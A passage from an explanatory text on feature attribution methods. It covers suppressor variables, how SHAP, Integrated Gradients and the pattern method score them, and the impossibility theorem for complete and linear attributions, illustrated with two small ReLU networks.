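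| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

With x2 alone, one can only guess the target. With x1 alone, one can be right 75% of the time, because x1 = 0 is ambiguous. The model x1 − x2 is always right. Several measures of importance for this model are easy to calculate:

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | −1 |
| Rise in squared error when the weight is set to zero | 2 | 1 |
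| Rise in squared error after shuffling | 4 | 2 |
| Covariance of the input with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

The first three describe how the model uses x2, while the covariance, which is zero, describes how x2 varies with the output in the data.

Wilming and colleagues propose that an input can be important only if it is statistically related to the target. They also derive formulas for a more general case with correlated Gaussian noise. In the best linear classifier, the suppressor's weight relative to that of x1 is −c·s1/s2, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs and s1 and s2 are the noise standard deviations. With c = 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude. With the same c and s1 three times s2, the ratio is −2.4. Picking the highest-scoring inputs therefore doesn't reliably exclude suppressors.

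Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, shuffling and deletion all give the suppressor a nonzero score. (The paper's formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared inputs, which is wrong for a linear model, but the correct score is also usually nonzero.) The methods that give it a score of zero use the relations among the inputs in the data. One is the pattern method of Haufe and colleagues (2014), which uses the covariances in the last row of the table.

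Using these relations isn't always enough. One version of SHAP fills in missing inputs according to their correlation with the known ones. In the example, it gives x2 a score of 0 at (2, 1), where x1 alone determines the target. At (0, 1), where x1 is ambiguous, it gives both inputs a score of −½, which seems reasonable because x2 resolves the ambiguity.

The proposed definition also misses inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the target is x1·x2. Neither input alone is related to the target, so under the definition neither can be important, although together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues studied only a linear problem and left interactions to future work. The pattern method can also miss effects that cancel in a linear fit, such as the effect of x1 in the running network.

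Whether the suppressor should score zero depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the sensor for x2 fails needs the weight of −1, because the predictions would fail too. A biologist looking for genes that differ between patients and healthy people needs a score of zero. Attributions like the engineer's are faithful to the model, and readers who treat them as facts about the data are misreading them.

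### The impossibility theorem

Even users who care only about the network can ask for more than attributions provide. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some widely used methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring certain kinds of behaviour. The theorem has these main conditions:

- The method is complete, relative to either a single baseline or the average output over a set of baselines.
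- The method is linear. For a sum of one-input functions, each input's score then comes from its own function alone.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave differently near the input but have the same output there and at the baseline.
- The question concerns behaviour in a small region around the input, and the baseline lies mostly outside it.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete and linear, and ordinary neural networks are a rich enough class. Two small ReLU networks with one input illustrate the argument:

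- A(x) = relu(x)
- B(x) = 3·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 0.5)

Networks A and B both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires a score of 1 for x = 1 in both networks. But raising x to 1.1 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.9. Adding a term for a second input, such as 0.5·x2, doesn't make the scores for x differ, because linearity keeps them at 1.

Suppose a user sees the score of 1 and concludes with probability p that raising x would raise the output. The user is right about A with probability p and right about B with probability 1 − p. These two probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if the user decided by coin toss. The theorem extends this argument to other questions, such as whether the network ignores an input. A user can't tell this from a score of 0, as x1's score at (2, 1) with a baseline of (−2, 0) showed.

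The richness condition is necessary. A ReLU network with one input and no biases can bend only at zero, so its output at x = 1 determines its slope there. For bias-free ReLU networks with more inputs, the result of Hesse and colleagues implies that dividing a nonzero input's Integrated Gradients score, computed with a zero baseline, by the input's value gives the exact slope with respect to that input.

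The baseline condition also matters. When Higgs and colleagues replaced missing inputs with values from nearby states, the pattern of Shapley values became similar to that of the slopes. The theorem doesn't apply to plain slopes because they aren't complete, and they give the correct answer to the question about A and B.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so scores may still be informative for the networks people train, which may behave more regularly than B. It also doesn't conflict with the good results for Integrated Gradients and Shapley-based methods in Koenen and Wright's simulations, which were about how much each input contributed relative to a baseline. Complete and linear scores measure that contribution when the effects are additive, while the theorem shows that they can't guarantee an answer to a different question.

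Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the network directly. To find out whether raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output, one can run the network at both values, which gives the right answer for A and B.

Answering a broad question with direct queries can take too many evaluations. Checking one change to each of 30 inputs takes 31 evaluations, but checking every combination of ten values per input takes 10^30. Queries also cover only the values tried. Testing B at x = 0.9, 1 and 1.1 would suggest that lowering x always raises the output, but lowering x below 0.5 reduces it.
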